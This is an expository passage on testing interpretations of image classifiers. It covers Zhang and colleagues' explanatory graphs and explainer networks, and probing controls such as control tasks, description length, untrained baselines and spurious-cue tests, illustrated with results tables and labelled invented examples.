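An extra noise component absorbs the activations that no node accounts for. The top layer has no layer above it, so its nodes have fixed positions in the image. This works because Zhang and colleagues cropped each photograph to the animal's box, which puts heads and tails in fairly predictable places. They had also trained the network further on such crops to tell one category of animal from everything else.

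### Location instability

Zhang and colleagues measured how consistently a node or filter marks the same part with a score called location instability. If a filter always responds to the shoulder, its peak should stay at a similar distance from the head. For a filter f and a labelled landmark k, such as the head, the score is the standard deviation of that distance over many images:

$$D_{f,k}=\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_I\!\left(\frac{\|p_k(I)-\hat p_f(I)\|}{\sqrt{w^2+h^2}}\right)}.$$

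Here p_k(I) is the landmark's position in image I, p̂_f(I) is the position of the filter's peak, and the denominator is the image's diagonal. The reported value is an average over landmarks and filters. If a peak is 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 diagonals from the head in three photographs, the score is 0.016. If the distances are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35, the score is 0.12.

These are the values for bird photographs from CUB-200-2011, with the head, back and tail as landmarks:

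| Target network | Raw filters | Graph nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.140 | 0.064 | 54% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.133 | 0.085 | 36% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.135 | 0.086 | 36% |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.194 | 0.107 | 45% |

Raw filters are a weak baseline. Those of the first three networks score in the same range as a detector that picks a random point in a square image. Such a detector would score about 0.10 for a landmark fixed at the centre and about 0.14 for one halfway between the centre and an edge.

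The comparison also favours the nodes, because the fitting rewards stable positions. In addition, Zhang and colleagues measured each node on the 20 images where it scored highest. A node's score depends partly on how close the activation is to its expected position, so those images will tend to show birds in typical poses.

The last row of the table gives some idea of how much the fitting contributes. The VAE-GAN learns to regenerate images rather than classify objects, yet the graph reduced instability more for it than for either ResNet. The graph can therefore find nodes with stable positions even in a network that was not trained to classify objects.

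A second experiment provides better evidence because it tested a task the second model was not fitted to do. Zhang and colleagues used three labelled heads per category to find heads in new photographs. For each labelled head, they selected the nodes that were active near it, then predicted the head's position in a new image from where the same nodes appeared. The table gives the normalised distance between the predicted and true positions, so lower is better. The other two methods used the same three labels.

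| Photographs | Graph | Linear SVM on fc7 | Object detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.413 |
| Six animals (PASCAL-Part) | 0.177 | 0.244 | 0.303 |
| 30 animals (ImageNet) | 0.125 | 0.184 | 0.246 |

Three examples are far too few to train an object detector properly, so the large lead over the last column means little. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of their method that used part labels to choose its patterns. It scored 0.092, 0.177 and 0.134 on the same three datasets, no better than the label-free graph.

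The results are modest in absolute terms. Only 20.3% of the predicted head boxes for PASCAL-Part reached an IoU of 0.5, and 39.1% for the 30 ImageNet animals, partly because the method doesn't estimate the size of the head. Each labelled head drew on a tenth of all the nodes for birds, about 6,000, and on 40% of them for PASCAL-Part. The experiment is good evidence that VGG-16's layers contain enough information to locate a head from a few examples, but it doesn't establish that any single node represents a head. Zhang and colleagues call the graph a rough representation and say it still has trouble separating textures from parts.

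### The explainer network

In *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a second neural network, the explainer, to turn the activations of one late layer into maps of object parts. The explainer reads the fourth of five convolutional layers in AlexNet and two similar networks, VGG-M and VGG-S, and the twelfth of 13 in VGG-16. They left out ResNets, whose shortcuts between layers can mix features from several layers in one map.

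The explainer uses the part maps to reconstruct the activations of the target network's fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. Zhang and colleagues can then feed the reconstruction back into the target network and check whether the network still identifies the animal correctly.

Inside the explainer, the activations take two routes. The "interpretable track" has two convolutional layers, in which each filter should respond to a single part. The "ordinary track" has one convolutional layer without this constraint, to capture textures and anything else that the interpretable track misses. The explainer scales the two outputs to a similar strength and mixes them:

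$$x_{\text{enc}} = p\,x_{\text{interp}}+(1-p)\,x_{\text{ordin}}.$$

The weight p is a number between 0 and 1 that the explainer learns along with everything else.

After each layer of the interpretable track, a mask removes most of every filter's map. It finds the strongest activation and places a template over it. Zhang, Wu and Zhu had introduced these templates in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*. For an n by n map, the template's value at position (i, j) is

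$$t_{ij}=\tau\max\!\left(1-\frac{\beta d_{ij}}{n},\,-1\right),$$

where d_ij is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the peak, τ is a small positive constant and β is 4. The mask multiplies each activation by the template's value, or by zero where that value is negative.

At this depth VGG-16 has a 14 by 14 map, and the template is positive only up to three steps from the peak, so at most 25 of the 196 positions can keep any activation. Every masked map would show a single compact spot even if the filter responded to grass, so pictures of these maps are not evidence that the filters detect parts.

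### The filter loss

During training, a filter loss pushes the filters of the interpretable track to produce such maps before any masking. It uses one positive template T for each of the n² possible peak positions, plus a negative template with the value −τ everywhere, for images that do not show the filter's animal. The fit between a map x and a template T is

$$p(x\mid T)=\frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Big(\sum_{ij}x_{ij}t_{ij}\Big),$$

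where Z_T makes the probabilities of all the maps add up to 1. The loss is the mutual information between maps and templates with a minus sign:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f=-\sum_T p(T)\sum_x p(x\mid T)\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)}.$$

The loss is low when each map clearly fits only one template. If a cat filter has a single sharp peak on the cat's head, only one template fits. If it has equal peaks on the head and a paw, two templates fit equally well, which leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty and raises the loss. The loss also rises if the filter responds to dogs as well as cats.

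Nothing in this loss refers to parts. Zhang and colleagues assume that a pattern found in only one place on an animal is probably a part, and that one found in many places is probably a texture. They count the left and right eyes as two different parts because their surroundings differ. By the same logic, a filter that found both wheels of a bicycle would have a higher loss than one that found only the front wheel, but Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on animals.

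The full training loss has three terms:

$$\mathrm{Loss}=\sum_{l}\lambda_l\|x_l-x_l^*\|^2-\eta\log p+\sum_f\lambda_f\,\mathrm{Loss}_f.$$

The first term compares the reconstructions x_l of fc6 and fc7 with the target network's own activations x_l*. The middle term grows as p falls, which pushes the explainer to rely on the interpretable track. The last term sums the filter losses. The constants λ and η weight the terms.

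The explainer needs no part labels, but information about categories can reach it through the filter loss as well as through the target network. Zhang and colleagues present the method as needing no labels, even for whole images, but their shortcut for computing the filter loss uses each image's category to decide whether a filter should match a positive or a negative template.

### Steadier filters and higher errors

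The explainer's filters had lower location instability than the target network's last convolutional layer in every comparison. For networks trained to tell one kind of animal from everything else, the explainer's instability was between 35.7% and 68.8% of the target's. Zhang and colleagues also report that a VGG-16 misclassified 2.03% of images with its own features and 2.17% with the explainer's reconstruction.

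These two results come from different experiments. The classification errors are from a VGG-16 that distinguishes six animals, and in networks of that type instability fell only to 72–85% of its original value. The table shows all three experiments with VGG-16.

| Task of the target network | Instability, target | Instability, explainer | Error, target | Error, explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six animals | 0.128 | 0.109 | 2.03% | 2.17% |
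| One animal against the rest | 0.139 | 0.090 | 1.34% | 6.12% |
| Birds against the rest | 0.137 | 0.049 | 1.09% | 6.04% |

In the last two rows, where the explainer's filters improved most, the error rose to between four and six times the target's. So for VGG-16, the explainer did not achieve both very steady filters and a close reconstruction in the same experiment.

Much of the fall in instability probably comes from the filter loss. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and colleagues had applied the same loss to ordinary classifiers, which had no target network to explain. Starting from ImageNet weights, these classifiers reached an instability of 0.088 to 0.096 on PASCAL-Part and 0.065 to 0.076 on CUB-200-2011. The explainers in the one-animal experiments, which did have to match a target network, reached nearly the same instability, with 0.090 to 0.097 on PASCAL-Part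 and 0.049 to 0.091 on CUB-200-2011.

The loss doesn't guarantee a low instability score, though. It doesn't use landmarks, so a filter could satisfy it with a single peak on the head in one photograph and on the tail in the next. To respond to the same part each time, the filter needs input that distinguishes that part from the others. Low instability is therefore decent evidence that the late layers of these networks contain decodable part information, but much weaker evidence that the target network itself separates the parts as the explainer does.

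### What reconstruction adds

Zhang and colleagues include the reconstruction of fc6 and fc7 to keep the part maps tied to the target network. An explainer that discarded most of its input would reconstruct these layers badly, so a good reconstruction rules this out. But classification error is a lenient test of the reconstruction. Naming one of six animals takes less than 2.6 bits of information per image, which the animals' heads alone might provide. Classifications based on two sets of features, with errors of 2.03% and 2.17%, could also differ on anywhere from 0.14% to 4.2% of the images, depending on how much their errors overlap.

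The explainer also starts training with weights copied from the target. Its first interpretable layer gets the weights of the target's last convolutional layer, and its fully connected layers get those of fc6 and fc7, so much of the computation that produces fc7 is already in place.

Reconstruction is also informative about parts only to the extent that the interpretable track contributes to it, and p is supposed to measure that track's share. For VGG-16, p was 0.86 with six animals, 0.87 with one animal from PASCAL-Part and 0.96 with birds. For VGG-M it was 0.90 with six animals and 0.81 with one, and for VGG-S it was 0.93 with six and 0.90 with one. The lowest value was 0.58, for AlexNet with birds. The preprint's summary table swaps the headings for one animal and six animals, as its category-by-category results show.

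In a short version of *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yang and Wu (2019) go too far when they take a p of 0.96 to mean that parts account for about 96% of the network's feature information. The training loss directly rewards a high p, and the value of p depends partly on the constant η, which they set lower for VGG-16 than for the other networks.

A track with a small weight can still carry a lot of information. If the ordinary track's output is multiplied by 0.04, a later layer can multiply it by 25 and recover the original. Switching off the ordinary track and measuring how much the error rises would be more informative.

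Zhang and colleagues also trained a variant with the same design that learns to classify the images instead of reconstructing fc6 and fc7. With six animals, its error was 5.22%, compared with 6.12% for the target VGG-M, and 5.43%, compared with 5.95% for VGG-S. For VGG-16, it was slightly worse than the target, at 2.49% compared with 2.03%. Across all the experiments, it did better than the target network in 7 of 11 comparisons.

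Zhang and colleagues do not count this variant's maps as an explanation of the target network, because the variant never learned to imitate one. Its low error shows that an explainer can classify this well without matching fc6 and fc7, so accurate classification through the reconstruction is poor evidence that the part maps reflect what the target network does. The variant does show that the late layer contains enough information for a classifier built largely from part-like filters.

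The explainer reads only one late layer in each network, so it cannot show how part information changes with depth. Fitting a separate explainer to every layer would produce a layer profile, but the explainer's own convolutional layers could distort it, as any non-linear decoder could. The explanatory graph covers four layers of VGG-16, but it fits each lower layer using positions found in the layer above, so its layers are not independent. Clustering treats each layer separately, although Wang and colleagues compared layers only for cars.

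## Tests of whether the decoder learns the task itself

A decoder can get a high part score either because the layer already represents the part or because the decoder itself learned to identify it. Several of the tests that help separate these cases come from research on language models, where decoders read properties of words, and need some changes to work for images.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares each decoder's score with its score on a control task that it could only learn by memorising. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the decoder reads a language model's activations for one word in a sentence and chooses among 45 tags, such as noun or verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has a randomly chosen tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always have tag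 12 and "ran" always tag 40. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the decoder has to recognise each word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the decoder's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Decoder | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
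| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. A decoder that can attach arbitrary tags to words this well could score highly even if ELMo hadn't sorted the words by part of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo has done so. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and penalties on large weights all made decoders more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way to restrain these decoders, but it mostly didn't make them more selective.

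The linear probe also reached 71.2% on the control task, so using a linear probe does not rule out memorising. Alain and Bengio had warned that a probe with too many inputs might fit even random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless.

An invented example shows that a more accurate decoder can be less selective. Two decoders read layer 4 of AlexNet and label patches of bicycles as wheel, saddle, handlebar or headlight. The linear probe gets 80% right with the real labels and 45% with random ones, so its selectivity is 35 points. A small neural network gets 84% and 78%, so its selectivity is 6 points. The small network's extra 4 points of accuracy may come from part information that layer 4 holds in a non-linear form. But the small network also learns random labels well, so the gain may instead come from it learning the task itself.

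*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but it leaves out the requirement that the same word always get the same label. If each occurrence had its own random label, every decoder would score at chance on the test examples, however much it had memorised. The review also says that high selectivity shows that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property, which is too strong. A linear probe that relies on road to detect wheels would also do badly on random labels, so it could be very selective.

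### A control task for image parts

Image patches, unlike words, almost never repeat exactly, so a control task for parts needs another way to decide which patches share a label. One option is to sort small patches of pixels into several hundred groups by appearance and give each group a random part name. The grouping should use the pixels rather than the activations of the layer under study, because groups made from those activations would be easy to separate in that layer and would make its control score too high.

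A decoder can also rely on position, since heads tend to be near the top of a cropped photograph. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. Its decoders predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning let the model recover the right answer, and states from early in the chain succeed more often. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 decoders at the study's main layers scored higher than the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

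To test a decoder that finds horses' heads, a researcher could divide each crop into a grid and, for each cell separately, shuffle the labels "head" and "not head" among the photographs. If 70% of the crops show the head in a particular cell, a decoder that always answers "head" there is right 70% of the time with both the real and the shuffled labels. If a decoder is more accurate with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, the difference has to come from what the patch looks like. This control would suit the box regression of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, which took the position of each peak as an input.

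Long, Gonzalez-Garcia, Fong and their colleagues published the main layer profiles for parts between 2014 and 2018, before Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, and the profiles include no control-task scores. Among the part studies, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's comparison of three train classifiers is the closest to a control task, but it changed the network instead of the labels.

Selectivity is harder to interpret across layers than within one. In ELMo, the linear probe is slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Selectivity rises only because the control score falls from 71.2% to 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, and that the probe uses word identity to predict the tags.

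This also means that the control score depends on the layer as well as the decoder. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after its prompting method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. The method would have ranked worst in the comparison by selectivity, though another test in the same paper had ranked it best. The problem would probably be larger for images. Early layers preserve the exact look of a patch, so random labels based on appearance should be easier to learn there. Selectivity could then rise with depth even if the layers were equally good for reading parts.

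### How strong the decoder should be

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of holding decoders back. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information. In the notation for parts, with H_g for the average log loss of decoder g on new examples,

$$I(y;h_l)=H(y)-H(y\mid h_l)\;\ge\;H(y)-H_g(y\mid h_l).$$

The entropy H(y) minus the decoder's loss is a lower bound on the information the layer has about y. This bound is below the true amount by the decoder's own error, so a better decoder always gives a better estimate. Suppose half of the images contain a wheel, which makes H(y) 1 bit. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.6 bits, the layer has at least 0.4 bits of information about wheels. If a neural network has a loss of 0.3 bits, the layer has at least 0.7 bits. Both bounds are correct, but the second is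 closer to the true amount. In the view of Pimentel and colleagues, a decoder that learns the task well has found information that was already in the layer.

They also object that control tasks favour decoders that are bad at memorising, although memory is a large part of knowing a language. The ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table with no learned weights. This objection matters less for object parts, because a researcher who studies a layer wants to know what the network contributes, not which wheel patches the decoder has stored.

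Pimentel and colleagues argue that a perfect decoder would do at least as well on the raw input as on any layer. They conclude that such a decoder would teach researchers about language and nothing about the representation. They largely accept the best reply to this argument, and recommend that future work measure "ease of extraction" instead, which they do not attempt themselves.

Their experiments also show how far real decoders are from perfect ones. They compared BERT, a language model that uses context, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers. Under their assumptions, BERT's activations must have at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in 6 of 11 languages, even though each decoder was the best of 50. They attributed this to limited training data. So even with the strongest decoders they could train, the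 estimates still partly reflected how easy the information was to learn.

In Hewitt and Liang's tests, a decoder with a hidden layer often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. They suspect that the decoder itself combined two clues, the final "s" and the fact that the word was a name. A part decoder could similarly combine "round" and "near the ground" into "wheel" even if the network had not yet done so. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger decoder still makes fewer mistakes overall, which is true but doesn't show whether the network or the decoder combined the clues.

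Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, let the decoder be large but charge for the effort it needs. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, and that only Alice has the labels. She has to send them in as few bits as possible. She sends a small block of labels without any compression. Both of them then train the same decoder on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the total length is

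$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

A decoder that learns quickly makes good predictions early on and gives a short code. Here is an invented case with 800 patches, each labelled "wheel" or "not wheel", and two layers, A and B:

| Patches in block | Decoder's training patches | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B |
|---|---|---|---|
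| 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The code length is 100 + 50 + 60 + 80 = 290 bits for layer A and 100 + 90 + 140 + 160 = 490 bits for layer B. The two decoders might well reach the same accuracy after training on all 800 patches, but the difference in code length would still show that wheels are easier to learn from layer A.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using a decoder with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 represents each word before ELMo has processed its context.

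| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Length, real tags | Length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At layer 0 the decoder is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags is much longer. Code length is also steadier than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed the decoder scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another it scored 97.38% on layer 1 and 97.48% on layer 2. The more accurate layer changed, but the ranking by code length stayed the same.

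Voita and Titov also tried a version that includes the decoder's weights directly in the code length and prunes units that add more to that length than they save. At layer 1, it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the control tags. The block-by-block code may be safer for images, since they mention earlier work by Blier and Ollivier in which the pruning version compressed image labels very poorly.

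Description length is the more useful of the two proposals for a layer profile, because it measures how easily a decoder can extract the part from each layer. But the length also depends on the decoder's design and training, and a layer with more activations may need a longer code just because the decoder has more weights to fit. The code can also be short because the decoder has learned an easier cue than the part itself. If road is easier to recognise than a wheel and nearly always appears with one, a decoder that detects road will produce a short code for the wheel labels.

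### Untrained baselines

A control task trains the decoder on the same network with different labels. An untrained baseline uses the original labels but gives the network random weights, so the difference between the decoder's scores on the trained and untrained networks is a fair estimate of the effect of training the network.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used this comparison to find out what training adds and removes. They made artificial images to control which features mattered. One set showed shapes such as triangles in various colours and textures. The other showed a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, where the large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. They trained AlexNets and ResNet-50s to name one feature, then froze the networks and trained linear probes to read all the features from the upper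 layers.

Probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and shape was easier to decode than texture. With the letters, probes decoded both shape and texture from that layer with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. A 60% score for decoding object parts could therefore owe very little to the network's training.

Training made the feature that the network had to name easier to read, unless its score was already at the ceiling. The other features generally became harder to read than in the untrained network, but their scores stayed above chance. This held for both AlexNet and ResNet-50.

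Scores for irrelevant features also fell from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet through the fully connected layers, in both trained and untrained networks. Some of that fall may be due to layer size, because Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the fully connected layers to 29 units for the coloured shapes and 95 for the letters, which left the probes with far fewer activations. Comparing a trained and an untrained network at the same layer avoids this problem.

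The experiments with redundant features are probably the most relevant to parts. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, training made colour almost perfectly readable from the AlexNet but made shape harder to read at some layers. When shape and texture were redundant, the network favoured shape, and texture became harder to read at the last convolutional layer. In both cases, the network favoured the feature that was easier to read before training.

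A bicycle's wheels, handlebars and frame are redundant in much the same way, since any one of them is often enough to identify it. Training may therefore strengthen wheels and weaken handlebars, even though both are useful. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from networks that had to tell apart 7 or 23 classes. A network that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object may need to keep more of its features.

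*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports how accurately probes read shape and texture from networks trained on ImageNet, using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Accuracy was 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture from AlexNet's convolutional layers, and 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture from ResNet-50 just before its final pooling. Given the results for untrained networks, these scores alone can't show whether training made shape easier or harder to read. The same applies to most of the part scores in earlier sections, which have no untrained baseline for comparison.

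An untrained baseline can mislead if accuracy is the only measure. Hewitt and Liang put their decoders on an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word representations:

| Layer | Accuracy, linear | Selectivity, linear | Accuracy, hidden layer | Selectivity, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

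With a hidden layer, the decoder is slightly more accurate on the untrained layer than on ELMo's second layer. Decoders on the untrained layer are also better at memorising random tags, so they can reach the same accuracy by memorising, and the result doesn't show that training added nothing to the second layer. In another part-of-speech test, Voita and Titov found a clearer gap in code length than in accuracy. Accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a random one, while the codes took 192 and 294 kilobits.

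### Probes that never saw the concept

Control tasks and untrained baselines cannot reveal that a probe has learned road instead of wheels, because road is also something that a trained network may represent well. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how far cues like this can take a probe. Their target network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the probes read the first block of its last stage. The concepts were 148 kinds of object from Broden, such as horse, car and building. For each concept, they did the following:

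1. Train a standard linear probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run the probe on more photographs without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing it.
3. Train another probe with these 50 mistakes as the positive examples and the original 50 photographs without the object as the negative ones.
4. Test both probes on the same new photographs, half of which contain the object.

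The standard probes were right 81% of the time on average. The probes trained on mistakes were right 74% of the time, although none of their training photographs showed the object. Guessing would give 50%, so cues other than the object were enough to produce 24 of the standard probes' 31 points above chance.

Some of these "spurious" cues may be related to the object. If a horse probe's mistakes are mostly photographs of cows, the new probe may learn legs and fur as well as grass, so the background may not account for all 24 points.

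Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also compared the two concept vectors for each object and found a mean cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". They take this as a sign that standard probes rely heavily on the same cues. The cosine is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because both probes used the same negative photographs. Suppose each concept vector were the average activation of its positive photographs (a or b) minus that of the shared negatives (c). If a, b and c were perpendicular and equal in length, a − c and b − c would still have a cosine of 0.5, because they share c.

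Each of these probes had about 100,000 inputs at the usual image size (the block has 2,048 maps of 7 by 7) and only 100 training photographs. All 148 probes classified every training photograph correctly. With so many inputs, many different sets of weights would have done so, and nothing pushes training towards the ones that use the object.

### Measuring what a probe responds to

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to replace plain accuracy. For "hard accuracy", they put the object on a random background and test the probe again. The "segmentation score" measures how much of the probe's evidence comes from the object. A linear probe's output is a sum, so it splits into a contribution φ from each position on the map:

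$$\phi_{h,w}=\frac{b}{HW}+\sum_c v_{c,h,w}\,z_{c,h,w}.$$

Here z is the activation, v is the probe's weight, b is its constant, and H and W are the height and width of the map. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that lies inside the object's mask. If a car probe gets 3 units of positive contributions from the car and 7 from the road and trees, it scores 0.3.

The table also includes probes trained to match the object's mask, as in Net2Vec, and "pooled" versions that use the same weights at every position.

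| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Standard, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Trained on masks | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Trained on masks, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |

The standard probe loses most of its lead over guessing when the background changes. Part of this loss could come from the editing, since pasted objects look unnatural and may disturb the activations. But the editing can't explain all of it, because the probe trained on masks loses only 4.3 points on the same test. The segmentation scores are harder to judge without knowing what share of the image the objects cover, because a probe whose evidence was spread evenly across the image would score exactly that share.

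The remaining measure, "augmentation robustness", compares the activations before and after a change that should not affect the concept, such as a horizontal flip. If Δz is the change in the activations and v has length 1, the score is

$$R=1-\operatorname{mean}\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z|}{\|\Delta z\|}.$$

A score of 1 means that the change has no effect on the probe's output. The standard probe scored 0.989 for flips and 0.938 for new backgrounds. A random direction would score about 0.997 and detect nothing, because almost any two directions in a space of 100,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The measure is therefore only useful alongside accuracy.

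Maps of φ also revealed cues that nobody had set out to test. The probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps because they helped it detect sky. Pooled probes relied on the corners less. The standard probe for "car" responded to wheels and road, while the one trained on masks responded more evenly across the car.

### Why parts are more exposed

The car probe that responds to wheels shows that a probe meant for an object can easily detect one of its parts instead. A probe meant for a part is likely to have a bigger problem with detecting the whole object, because the target network was trained to name objects and they are easy to read from its late layers. Images of a horse's tail without the rest of the horse are also much rarer than images of a horse without grass.

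Suppose a test has 100 photographs with a horse's tail and 100 without one, and 20 of the second group show a horse from the front. A probe that detects horses and ignores tails would be wrong only on those 20, so it would score 90%. Changing the background would not expose the problem, since the horse would still be there. A better test would use only photographs of horses, some with the tail visible and some without. For masks, the negative examples should include other parts of the same animal.

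Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, applied a similar idea to the border between a finely detailed region and a smooth one, a concept that is neither a part nor an object. A probe could pass the ordinary test by detecting any border, so they also tested whether probes could distinguish this kind from other object boundaries. Their earlier probes for concepts from Broden did not work well on other ImageNet photographs. They give no figures for this, but it would be expected if the probes had learned cues particular to Broden.

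Pimentel and colleagues offer a way to put the problem into numbers. They compare the information in a representation with the information in something simpler computed from it, which they call a control function. For parts, a natural choice would be the class ĉ that the network itself predicts, since the network computes it from every layer. The gain

$$G_l=H(y\mid\hat c)-H(y\mid h_l)$$

is the information that layer l has about the part beyond the network's own answer. If nearly every photograph classified as a bicycle shows a wheel, H(y | ĉ) is close to zero for those photographs, and they can contribute almost nothing to the gain.

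Relying on the object can also change the shape of a part decoder's layer profile. On ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio's probes for object classes improved at almost every block. A part decoder that relies on the object would improve with them, even if the part itself became no easier to read. In small ResNets, Konz and colleagues found that probes for "snake", which they defined by 17 ImageNet classes, kept improving with depth. Their probes for the borders did best in the middle layers, although the border test set had only 20 images.

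Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that choosing a layer by accuracy may favor a late layer where the probe represents the concept worse. They tested this only briefly, and only for objects. If it also holds for parts, the highest score in a part profile is the one that most needs checking.

### When the decoder is the one that fails

A decoder can also make a layer seem to hold less information than it does, especially if the decoder reconstructs an image from the layer's activations. If a wheel comes out as a grey blur, the layer may have lost the spokes, or the decoder may have failed to reconstruct them.

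*Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) separates these explanations with a reference autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. Unlike the classifier, the autoencoder is trained to preserve details such as the spokes. If its wheel is blurred too, the decoder or the compression probably caused the blur. If the autoencoder reproduces the spokes and the decoder on the classifier's layer doesn't, the classifier has probably discarded them or stored them in a form that the decoder can't use. The comparison is fairest when both decoders have the same design and receive the same number of values.

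Schneider and Vlachos found that reconstructions from the classifier kept more of the information that matters for classification, although the autoencoder kept more about the image as a whole. In an extended version, *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), they report that non-experts could use the images to identify concepts relevant or irrelevant to the classifier.

A decoder trained on many bicycles can learn that bicycles have wheels and draw two of them whenever the layer indicates a bicycle. Photographs of bicycles with a wheel removed are therefore a better test than photographs of complete ones. A researcher could run the network on these photographs and see whether the decoder still draws the missing wheel.

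### Controls for a claim about several layers

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that wheels become steadily easier to read from layer 1 to layer 5 of AlexNet. The scores below are invented, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Linear probe for "wheel" | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs, trained network | 62% | 74% | 80% | 84% | 87% |
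| All photographs, untrained network | 60% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| Bicycles only, trained network | 58% | 69% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Bicycles only, untrained network | 57% | 62% | 63% | 63% | 62% |

The top row supports the claim, and the row below it shows that training accounts for most of the rise. But when every photograph shows a bicycle and only some show a wheel, the trained network's lead over the untrained one is 1, 7, 12, 11 and 9 points at layers 1 to 5, with the peak at layer 3. This suggests that the top row's improvement after layer 3 comes mainly from recognising bicycles.

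The researcher should give the probe the same number of activations at each layer, for example by taking a random subset, and choose any settings using photographs outside the test set. Several untrained networks are better than one because random weights vary. A control task at every layer shows where the probe can memorise most easily, and code length shows whether the probe learns faster from one of two layers with similar accuracy. If the claim is about where the wheel is, shuffling labels within each grid cell removes the help the probe gets from position.

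Testing five layers in each of six networks, one trained and five untrained, with both real and random labels requires 60 linear probes for each set of photographs. Training the probes takes little computing power. Finding enough photographs of bicycles without a visible wheel is likely to be harder.

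## Tests of whether the network uses the part information

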